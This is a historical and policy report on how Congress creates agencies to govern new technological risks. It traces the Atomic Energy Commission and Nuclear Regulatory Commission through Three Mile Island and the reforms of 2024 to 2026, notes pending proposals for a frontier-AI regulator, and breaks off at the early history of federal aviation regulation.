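# How Congress has created new agencies for novel technological risks

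## What it takes to create a federal agency

A federal agency is an organization within the United States government that carries out laws. Congress may ban the sale of unsafe drugs, for instance, and an agency's staff then write detailed rules, review applications, inspect factories and bring cases against offenders. Since 1945, each new technological danger has raised the question of whether an existing agency can handle it or Congress should create another. Congress created an agency for atomic energy in 1946, the year after Hiroshima. After thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States, Congress gave the existing Food and Drug Administration more power in 1962. Senators have proposed a new regulator for social media and other digital platforms more than once, but Congress has not created one.

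The Constitution contains no procedure for creating an agency. Garvey and Stiff (2023), in *Congress’s Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*, trace Congress's power to create agencies to several passages read together: its own lawmaking powers, its power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying them out, and a reference to federal officers whose posts "shall be established by law". The First Congress used this power in 1789 to create the Departments of Foreign Affairs, War and the Treasury. Some members wanted to put several people in charge of the Treasury, partly to keep it out of the president's hands, but Congress rejected the idea for fear that such a body could not manage the new government's finances.

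### Kinds of agency

An executive agency has a single head, whom the president may dismiss at any time and for any reason. Congress put the Department of Energy, for example, under a secretary whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. An executive agency can also be outside any department, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is.

A regulatory commission has several members who serve fixed terms, usually with a balance between the parties. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, has five. Congress has often added for-cause removal protection, which allows the president to dismiss a member only for stated faults such as neglect of duty, though the Supreme Court revisited this protection in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) lists other features of independence, such as sending budget requests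 directly to Congress, arguing cases in court without the Justice Department, and testifying to Congress without White House clearance. An agency can count as independent without having all of these features, and some features are not based on statute. For example, commissions were exempt from White House review of their draft rules only because of a 1993 order by President Clinton, and President Trump largely ended that exemption with an order in February 2025.

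An office inside a department has at least one official between it and the president. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, is part of the Department of Energy, and its head answers to the secretary. Congress created the NNSA by statute, but department heads create many such offices themselves. The categories can overlap. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate trade in electricity and gas, is also part of the Department of Energy, but a statute protects its five members from dismissal without cause.

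Politicians fight over an agency's design because it outlasts them. Lewis argues in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* that they insulate agencies from political control to lock in their own preferences. Most of this happens when an agency is created, since Congress rarely redesigns one later, as Berry and Gersen (2017) note in *Agency Design and Political Control*. To test whether design affects what agencies do, they also tracked federal spending across congressional districts. A district's political circumstances, such as having a representative from the president's party, can change how much money it receives, and they found that the size of this effect depended on how many political appointees held an agency's senior positions. They concede that spending is an imperfect proxy for regulation, but few outputs can be compared across agencies.

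### Three routes

The ordinary way to create a federal agency is through an enabling statute, an act of Congress that establishes an agency or gives it its powers. Both houses must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each house vote to override a veto. A bill can fail at many points. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) notes that it must get through several committees and both chambers, that senators can place anonymous holds on it, and that a minority of the Senate can use the filibuster to keep it from a vote.

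Presidents could once create agencies more easily. Richard Nixon formed the EPA in 1970 through a reorganization plan, which moved or merged agencies and took effect unless Congress objected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), that authority lapsed in 1984, and members of both houses introduced bills in 2025 to revive it.

The remaining route is an order by the president or a department head. Howell and Lewis credit presidents and their appointees, acting by order or by plan, with creating more than half of the 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995. Their best example is the Peace Corps, which sends volunteers to poorer countries. In 1960, two Democrats in Congress introduced a bill only to study the idea, and Republicans dismissed it as a "juvenile experiment". Once in office, John F. Kennedy created the Corps by executive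 order. By the time Congress took up a statute for it, the Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and closing it would have meant fighting everyone who had come to support it.

Department heads rely on two powers to create offices within their departments. They can hand work to subordinates, and a general law called the housekeeping statute lets them issue regulations for running their departments. In 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare used both powers to set up an Office of Human Development Services. The Comptroller General, who audits federal spending for Congress, found the move lawful.

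An executive or department order cannot give an agency power over the public that Congress has never granted. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided". A secretary can move an existing power to a new office, but if nobody in the department has the power to license a product, the new office will not have it either. Agencies created by order also tend not to last as long. In Howell and Lewis's data, agencies that Congress founded by statute lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 12.1 for those founded by department order and 8.8 for those founded by executive order. These averages do not adjust for agencies that were still operating when the data ended, so they are a guide only to relative lifespans.

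### What the statute has to settle

When Congress creates an agency by statute, it must specify many things, beginning with the agency's mission. The statute must supply what the courts call an intelligible principle, a standard that guides the agency's use of its power. This requirement is easy to meet. The Supreme Court has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest", and as of 2023 it had not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935 (Garvey and Stiff 2023). The drawback of loose wording is that it leaves more of the policy to the agency. Congress may also give an agency a dual mandate, to both promote an industry and regulate its safety, and these goals can conflict.

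Congress must also grant the agency each of its powers. Rulemaking power lets the agency issue requirements with the force of law, normally after it has published a draft, taken public comments and explained its reasons. Licensing is stronger because it bars an activity until the agency approves it; for products, this is usually called premarket approval. Inspection power lets the agency's staff enter premises and see records; without it, they know only what companies choose to tell them. Penalties give companies a reason to comply. Emergency orders let the agency stop an activity at once, before it has finished a rule or a full hearing. An agency can have some of these powers and lack others. One that can write rules but cannot issue emergency orders, for example, has to let a dangerous product stay on sale while it drafts a rule.

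Congress also decides how long the agency's powers last and how closely to oversee their use. It can set a sunset date on which a power expires, or require the agency to report a planned action and wait for a set period so that lawmakers have time to block it. It must also decide whether the federal law will displace state law. This displacement, called preemption, can be as contentious as anything the new agency would do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that coupled the power to block models with a clause overriding state AI laws.

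The last major requirement is staff and offices, which Congress usually supplies by moving existing bureaus into the new agency. Only Congress can move a bureau when a statute has assigned its work to a particular department. The Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created the Department of Homeland Security, gave the president 60 days to submit a plan for transferring agencies, personnel, assets and obligations to the new department. A transfer gives the new agency experienced staff from the first day, but they bring their old habits and loyalties with them.

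### Creating, empowering and funding

Creating an agency, giving it powers and funding it are separate acts, and Congress or a president can do one without the others. Franklin Roosevelt created the Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order in 1941 to combat racial discrimination in the defense industries, at a time when no civil rights bill could pass Congress, and paid for it out of discretionary funds. The commission could receive and investigate complaints but could not prosecute anyone. The next year Representative Vito Marcantonio of New York introduced a bill to make it a statutory agency that could order employers to stop discriminating, but the bill never left committee. Howell and Lewis consider the commission's importance largely symbolic, though they add that the next four presidents built on it with bodies that had progressively stronger enforcement powers.

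Congress funds an agency through an appropriation, an act separate from the law that creates the agency. Without one, the agency may not spend money, even if its statute authorizes the spending. Congress can also fund an agency but forbid it to spend money on a particular activity, as it has done to restrict the enforcement of federal marijuana laws. Opponents of an agency can therefore try every year to cut off its funding, without having to repeal its statute.

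An office can have a title and a budget but little authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* describes a 1987 dispute in which Jamie Whitten, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, was angry about the administration's conservation policy and cut all funds for the assistant secretary of agriculture in charge of the Forest Service and the Soil Conservation Service. In the compromise that followed, Congress provided $416,000 to fund the official in a new position, assistant secretary for "special purposes," with no authority over either service.

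Presidents have less freedom to dismantle agencies than to create them. In January 1973 Nixon announced that he would request no money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency, and its head told its grant recipients to begin winding down. Congress had ordered the grant programs to run until June 1975. A federal court stopped the closure because a president's budget request does not repeal a statute.

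### Whose territory

Each committee of Congress has jurisdiction over certain subjects and the agencies that deal with them, and can hold hearings, rewrite bills and question officials. A bill for a new agency normally goes to the committee on government operations in each chamber, and in the House it may also go to every committee with a claim on the programs involved. Any of these committees can delay or change the bill, and their members have reason to, because a new agency takes work and staff from departments they already oversee and may answer to a different committee. Federal spending in their districts may also matter to them. Berry and Gersen cite studies in which districts whose representatives sat on the House Armed Services or Small Business Committee received more federal funds, though other studies found no such gain from a seat on Appropriations.

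Homeland security is the clearest case of how hard it is to change committee jurisdictions. Congress found it easier to merge 22 federal agencies into one department than to consolidate its own committees' authority over them. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 counted 86 committees and subcommittees with some jurisdiction over the new department and recommended a single main point of oversight in Congress. In September 2004, a temporary House select committee proposed a permanent Committee on Homeland Security. The Congressional Research Service noted that several standing committees already held most of the authority at the time. Each chamber named a lead committee but did not remove the others' authority. By 2011, more than 100 panels claimed jurisdiction, including the Senate's committee on aging, according to Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security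 Policy* (2011). Good Authority's *There’s just one Department of Homeland Security*, written two decades after the department's founding, still put the number above 90. By then, Congress had carried out every other major recommendation of the commission.

The same problem has already arisen with artificial intelligence. In November 2026, after Democrats had won both houses, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the party's senators were debating how to set limits on the technology quickly. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked the two candidates for majority leader to consider a select committee on AI that would complement the existing committees. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, proposed a joint committee with members from both parties and a stronger role for the existing committees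 (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Neither man suggested that any committee give up jurisdiction, which makes the proposals easier to pass but would leave a future AI regulator with many overseers.

### Does it take a disaster?

Many people can stop a bill to create an agency, but a catastrophe sometimes helps one pass. Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the agenda a focusing event. The Congressional Research Service cites the Department of Homeland Security as a case where such an event helped, but it also observes that many reorganizations became law only after hearings and earlier bills spread over several Congresses. Both can be true of the same agency if a disaster speeds the passage of a plan that someone had already drafted. Judging how much the disaster contributed requires knowing what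 had been proposed beforehand, and also examining disasters that produced no agency and agencies created without a disaster.

As of December 2026, no statute specifically authorizes a federal agency to license or halt frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them.

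## The Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1945 to 1980

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the first agency that Congress created after the Second World War to control a dangerous new technology. It took over the nuclear weapons program in January 1947 and began regulating privately owned reactors in the mid-1950s. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC still licenses the country's reactors, and AI researchers often cite it as a precedent. Congress created the AEC in direct response to the atomic bomb, but no reactor accident prompted it to create the NRC. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial plant, changed how the NRC worked but did not lead to its replacement.

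### Civilian or military control

The War Department began planning the peacetime control of atomic energy before the public knew that the bomb existed. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, General Royall and William Marbury, a private lawyer, worked on legislation with the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. They wanted the military to stay in control long after the war. On October 3, 1945, about eight weeks after Hiroshima, President Truman urged Congress to act. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado sponsored the department's bill.

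The May–Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under a commission of part-time members, on which military officers could serve, with an administrator to run its daily work. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how researchers in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had tolerated military control during the war but now wanted to exchange their findings freely. They particularly disliked the proposed penalties for security violations, ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. But Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable.

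The bill's opponents wrote to members of Congress, visited them and talked to reporters. According to TIME's *The Guilty Men*, the House Military Affairs Committee received so many of their protests that it began to rework the bill. Some opponents talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation.

In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan used a procedural move to hold up the May–Johnson bill, but he failed to set up a joint committee of both houses. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat in his first year as a senator, then persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired. The new committee mattered because the bill's supporters were strongest in the military committees. According to EBSCO's account, opponents of the bill got the hearings moved to McMahon, who shared many of their views. Truman withdrew his support for the bill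 late in 1945, and McMahon introduced a substitute on December 20.

McMahon's committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Truman endorsed the main lines of the new bill in a letter of February 1, 1946, and asked for an all-civilian commission (Truman Library, 1946). General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, opposed it. According to Atomic Archive, he objected that the bill's security provisions were weak, that the military had too small a role, and that a full-time commission would attract less eminent members than a part-time one.

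TIME's *All Over Again* reported that the senators all wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, even though the scientists insisted there was no secret left to keep. In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada, and support for tight security grew. Vandenberg won the armed forces a formal liaison committee that could take its disagreements with the commission to the president. The final act also had harsher penalties than the May–Johnson bill, including a possible death sentence for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

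Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, after almost a year of drafting and negotiation (*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, The President and the Bomb). It created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Only the government could own fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and the act severely restricted access to technical data. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010) calls the result "a virtual Government monopoly of the technology."

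The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. The AEC had to keep the committee fully informed, and both chambers referred atomic energy bills to it. Unlike the Department of Homeland Security, the AEC had one main overseer in Congress, whose members came to know the subject well. Most also came to want more reactors than the AEC did, and to want them sooner.

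The bombing of Hiroshima explains the timing of the 1946 act but much less of the agency's design, since the War Department had begun work on a bill before the bombing and Congress rejected it. Civilian control resulted from the scientists' campaign and McMahon's success in moving the subject to a new committee.

### One agency for promotion and safety

The 1946 act did not allow a commercial nuclear industry. Congress reversed that policy eight years later, again because of the Cold War. Walker and Wellock write that energy forecasts at the time showed no immediate need for nuclear power. Officials feared, however, that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a civilian industry first. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that countries short of power would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race." President Eisenhower also wanted to show that a technology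 known for its destructiveness could do some good.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and operate reactors under license, but the government still owned the fuel. The act told the AEC, which also ran the weapons program, to encourage wide participation in peaceful uses of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. No commercial plant was operating yet, and few people in Congress saw a conflict between promoting the industry and regulating it. An accident could ruin the industry, so its promoters also had reason to care about safety.

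The AEC issued licenses in two steps. A company first submitted a safety analysis and, if the AEC found it acceptable, received a construction permit. When the plant was finished, the AEC checked that it met all safety requirements and issued an operating license. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application alongside the AEC's staff, and the commissioners made the final decision. A company could start building before its design was complete, as long as it gave "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public.

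AEC officials knew their approach was debatable but saw no alternative. Engineers did not yet know, for example, how reactor steel would hold up under years of radiation, and the agency wanted companies to try several designs. Its officials worried more about excessive rules than weak ones. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the benefits of atomic energy could be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

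The Joint Committee pushed the AEC to develop nuclear power faster. Utilities were cautious, because nuclear plants cost much more to build than coal plants and were not expected to make quick profits. By August 1955 five companies or groups had announced plans for reactors, more than the AEC had expected, but the committee's Democrats were unimpressed. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore introduced a bill requiring the AEC itself to build six pilot plants of different designs. Congress narrowly defeated it, but the AEC remained under pressure to show results.

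In 1956 the AEC had its first serious dispute over safety. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fissile material than it consumes, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on the shore of Lake Erie. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had reservations about the design, but the AEC granted the construction permit anyway, which infuriated the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In 1957 Congress wrote the advisory committee into law and required it to report publicly on reactor applications. The same statute, the Price–Anderson Act, subsidized the industry by limiting what companies would have to pay after an accident, because utilities and their suppliers had said they would not build reactors without such protection.

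### How the AEC lost public trust

For a decade the AEC had few plants to license, but then utilities began ordering them in large numbers. Walker and Wellock count four orders in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants were designed to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while operating experience was limited to plants of 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year to more than 18 months, and utility executives complained bitterly.

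The larger plants also raised a new safety problem. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fuel is still radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the core can melt unless an emergency system quickly floods it. Engineers were confident that in small plants the containment building, the thick structure around the reactor, would hold even if the core melted. In 1967 a task force that the AEC had set up at the urging of its advisory committee concluded that containment might fail in a large plant, so the public's safety would depend on the emergency cooling system.

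Nobody had tested such a system under realistic conditions. The AEC had planned to do so with an experimental reactor in Idaho, but it was repeatedly delayed. The agency's regulatory staff protested as it moved money from this and other safety projects to the fast breeder reactor, which it considered a national priority. This is the clearest example of the conflict in the dual mandate, since the same commissioners set the budgets for safety research and for the technology they wanted to promote.

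In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break. The tests showed that the AEC's methods for predicting such an accident were unreliable, but they did not prove that the emergency systems would fail, because the model differed from a commercial reactor in many ways.

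The AEC kept the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee while a task force studied them. In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the agency published interim standards that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded two years earlier to oppose the misuse of technology, called the standards vague, and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories had similar doubts.

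The AEC then held public hearings, hoping to resolve the question for all plants at once so that opponents could not raise it against every license. The hearings began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. They led to only small, though important, changes to the standards, but the testimony showed that the AEC's own experts were divided, and newspapers put the dispute on their front pages.

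Other controversies had already damaged the agency, including one over thermal pollution. Nuclear plants discharge warm water into rivers and lakes, which can harm fish. In the late 1960s environmentalists asked the AEC to regulate this, and it replied that the 1954 act gave it power only over radiation. The Justice Department and the courts agreed. However, the AEC also opposed bills that would have let it regulate the discharges unless they covered coal and oil plants too, because it feared that nuclear plants would become less competitive. A regulator with no duty to promote the industry would have had less reason to oppose the bills.

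Critics also attacked the AEC's limits on routine radiation releases. In 1969 Minnesota required a new plant to keep its releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed, but federal courts later ruled that the 1954 act, as amended, preempted the state's limit. Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, estimated that exposing the whole population to the permitted dose would cause 17,000 additional cancers a year, and later raised the estimate to 32,000. Most specialists thought these estimates were far too high, since the whole country could never receive the dose permitted at a plant's fence. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed cutting permissible releases by a factor of about 100. The industry protested, and many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the lower limits.

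The AEC suffered its worst defeat in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC feared that full reviews would delay licenses, so it decided to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and to put off considering environmental issues in licensing cases until March 1971. Its hearing boards would consider them only if someone raised them. Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC, saying that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act."

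Nixon appointed James Schlesinger, a budget official, as chairman of the AEC that summer. Schlesinger and his colleagues decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience in Florida that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles and would act mainly as a referee. Some environmentalists welcomed the speech, but the agency's reputation did not recover. In 1972 it had to abandon a plan to bury highly radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine because the site proved unsuitable, as the state geologist and other scientists had warned.

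The dual mandate explains only part of this. Any regulator would have struggled with applications that grew twelve times as fast as its staff, and the Vietnam War had made Americans less willing to trust the government. Walker and Wellock, who were NRC staff historians when they wrote, point out that the AEC's regulators demanded high standards and imposed some requirements over the industry's objections. Still, the AEC's conduct after the Idaho tests is hard to explain without its role as a promoter. Its leaders knew that bad news could threaten support for the breeder reactor and slow the licensing of new plants, so they tried to contain it.

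### The split of 1974

People had suggested separating promotion from regulation soon after the 1954 act, but the idea seemed premature because the industry was so small. By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. An accident at a small Army reactor in Idaho had killed three operators in 1961, and some of the fuel in the Lagoona Beach reactor had melted in 1966, but neither event led Congress to reorganize the AEC.

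In June 1973, Nixon proposed dividing the Atomic Energy Commission, an idea almost twenty years old, as part of a larger plan for energy research. The proposal became more urgent that October, when Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States and oil prices rose steeply. The administration wanted nuclear plants to replace some of the imported oil, and Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing them, presumably faster.

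The proposal drew support from people who disagreed about nuclear power. Critics wanted a regulator that would put safety first because it had no industry to promote. Utilities and the White House wanted one that would issue licenses without long delays. Both groups could support the bill because it settled who would regulate reactors but not how strict the regulator should be.

The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its laboratories, weapons work and reactor development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The licensing and safety work went to the NRC, which began operating in January 1975. Like the AEC, the NRC had five members whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its oversight work among other committees.

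The NRC had the same staff and did much of the same work as before. But according to Walker and Wellock, it now made the final decisions on safety, so officials responsible for developing reactors could no longer overrule them so easily. Its mission was also narrower, because the 1974 act gave it no duty to promote nuclear power.

In March 1975, during the NRC's first months, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to search for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. That October the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated that the risks from nuclear power were very small compared with those from fires, dam failures and other hazards. Critics said the study had overlooked many ways an accident could start and that its data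 did not support its summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling system came on as designed. But the instruments did not clearly show what was happening, and the operators did not recognize the leak. They reduced the emergency flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

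Over the following days, officials gave the public conflicting assessments of the danger. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode, although his staff later found that there was too little oxygen for that. About 144,000 people left the area. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. Walker's book *Three Mile Island* nevertheless calls the accident the most important single event in the first fifty years of American nuclear power regulation.

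President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, headed by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, in October 1979, found that the main problems lay with people and institutions, and that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if the operators had left it alone. The commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures, and the NRC. The agency had concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected smaller failures. It had also written so many detailed rules that both the companies and the agency came to equate following them with safety. The commission saw signs that the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC, and concluded that the NRC as it stood could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

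Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reached similar conclusions. In testimony on *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, the GAO called the NRC's performance over its first five years complacent, and said that the commissioners had neither set measurable goals nor defined their own role. Later that year, GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) compared eight investigations of the accident. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies they identified for some time but had not considered most of them important. For example, a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling.

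These findings suggest that splitting the AEC had not been enough. The 1974 act removed the legal conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, but the staff who moved to the NRC kept their long-held assumptions, including that an accident this severe was almost impossible.

### One administrator or five commissioners

The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator who would answer to the president, and creating a separate committee of outside members to oversee the agency's work. This would have turned the NRC from a regulatory commission into an executive agency. The Kemeny Commission argued that the five commissioners had trouble agreeing on priorities and that nobody was clearly in charge of the staff. The industry was relieved that it did not recommend stopping the construction of new plants.

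Carter accepted many of the commission's recommendations but not the single administrator. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) explained that he would keep the NRC as a commission and make its chairman the principal executive officer. He did this through a reorganization plan that he sent to Congress in March 1980. The law on such plans did not let a president abolish an independent regulatory agency, so switching to a single administrator would probably have required a statute.

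The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) divided authority between the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the full commission. The five members together kept the power to set policy, make rules, and decide cases. The chairman took charge of the agency's administration and could act for it in an emergency without first getting the other members' votes.

John Ahearne, whom Carter had made NRC chairman in place of Hendrie, had to present the commission's objections to the plan to Congress. According to *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, the commission believed the plan would make the agency's structure worse and create distrust among its leaders without making plants any safer. Ahearne then told the committee that he personally disagreed. The GAO took a middle view, that the chairman needed more power over daily operations if Congress kept the commission. In May,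 Carter amended the plan to give the other commissioners more say in choosing senior staff. In his message to Congress, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress* (1980), he said he wanted to improve management while keeping "the advantages of the Commission form." The plan took effect that October.

The Three Mile Island accident changed how the NRC regulated more than how it was organized. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980. It tightened operator training and testing and stationed at least two of its inspectors at every site. It also set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry, because other plants had reported similar problems and nobody had put the reports together. The NRC already had the power to do most of this, so the reforms did not have to wait for Congress to pass a new statute.

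After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required utilities to prepare evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant, but it could not force state governments to take part. New York refused to cooperate on plans for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that evacuation would be impossible. The NRC licensed Shoreham for low-power testing, but the plant never went into commercial operation.

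### The industry inspects itself

Utilities responded to the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island faster than Congress did. That December, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body based in Atlanta. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant and compare it with the best in the industry. It also circulates reports of equipment failures and operating errors so that other plants can avoid them.

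INPO has no legal authority but considerable influence. It gives its findings to a company's senior executives, and the heads of all the utilities learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's assessments. Each company has an interest in the others' performance because, as Three Mile Island made obvious, a serious accident at one plant could lead to stricter rules or a shutdown for all of them.

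The drawback is that INPO does not publish its plant evaluations, on the theory that secrecy makes staff more candid, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict it is. INPO also works alongside the NRC, whose power to shut a plant down gives companies another reason to fix problems before it finds them. For these reasons, INPO is weak evidence that an industry can regulate itself without a public agency behind it.

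### The NRC's mission since 2024

Utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, and for decades the NRC mostly oversaw existing plants. When interest in new designs returned, critics in both parties said that the agency was too slow and that delay was harmful too, partly because it prolonged reliance on fossil fuels. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to licensing efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025 that describes its work as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

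President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. It directed the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to completely revise its regulations by November 2026. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order instructed the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The 1954 act had also used the word "encourage" in its instructions to the AEC. The order could not change the NRC's statutory duties, so the NRC has to carry it out by issuing new rules.

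The NRC did not meet the November deadline for the full revision. In September 2026 its chairman, Ho Nieh, told a reporter that the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The agency had already proposed narrower environmental reviews and changes to its radiation protection rules. In July it issued a 553-page licensing proposal, which Patel (2026) called possibly the most consequential in a generation in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale 2026) describes another broad proposal, made in September, that would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants.

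The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October. It lets companies support a commercial application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already authorized. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and explain how their plant differs from the test reactor. The NRC writes that the rule contributes to the "safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, which is close to the wording of the agency's new mission statement.

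Two further rules change procedures that grew out of the disputes of the 1950s and 1970s. On October 30 the NRC set up faster tracks for contested licensing hearings, aiming to finish the simplest cases in about six months and most others in about a year, according to Newsroom America. In November it narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress had written into law after the AEC disregarded the committee's doubts about Lagoona Beach. The committee will concentrate on new designs and other issues with a significant bearing on safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change.

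The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's nuclear orders had compromised the NRC's political independence, partly by requiring it to submit rule changes to the White House for approval. Trump had also dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025. Nieh rejected the criticism. He told Murphy that the NRC still made its own regulatory decisions and would take longer than 18 months if a case required it.

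Unlike the AEC, the NRC does not fund or build reactors, and the Energy Department remains responsible for promoting nuclear technology. But Congress has now told the NRC to weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as the dangers, and the president has given it deadlines. How it handles an application that raises a difficult safety question as the 18-month deadline approaches will be a better test of the reforms than how quickly it decides easy applications.

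## The Federal Aviation Agency, 1926 to 1967

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aviation, certifies aircraft and pilots, and runs the air traffic control system. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in a single act, but it built federal control of aviation through three main statutes, in 1926, 1938 and 1958. The last created the Federal Aviation Agency, which took its present name in 1967. Fatal crashes helped bring about the two later statutes, though in both cases proposals for a new agency predated the crashes.

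### Regulation at the industry's request

In the early 1920s the federal government did not license pilots or inspect aircraft. Aviation industry leaders thought flying would never reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, and according to the FAA's short history, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at their urging. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy, maintain navigation aids and investigate accidents. It also required the secretary to foster air commerce, so aviation had a dual mandate 28 years before nuclear power did.

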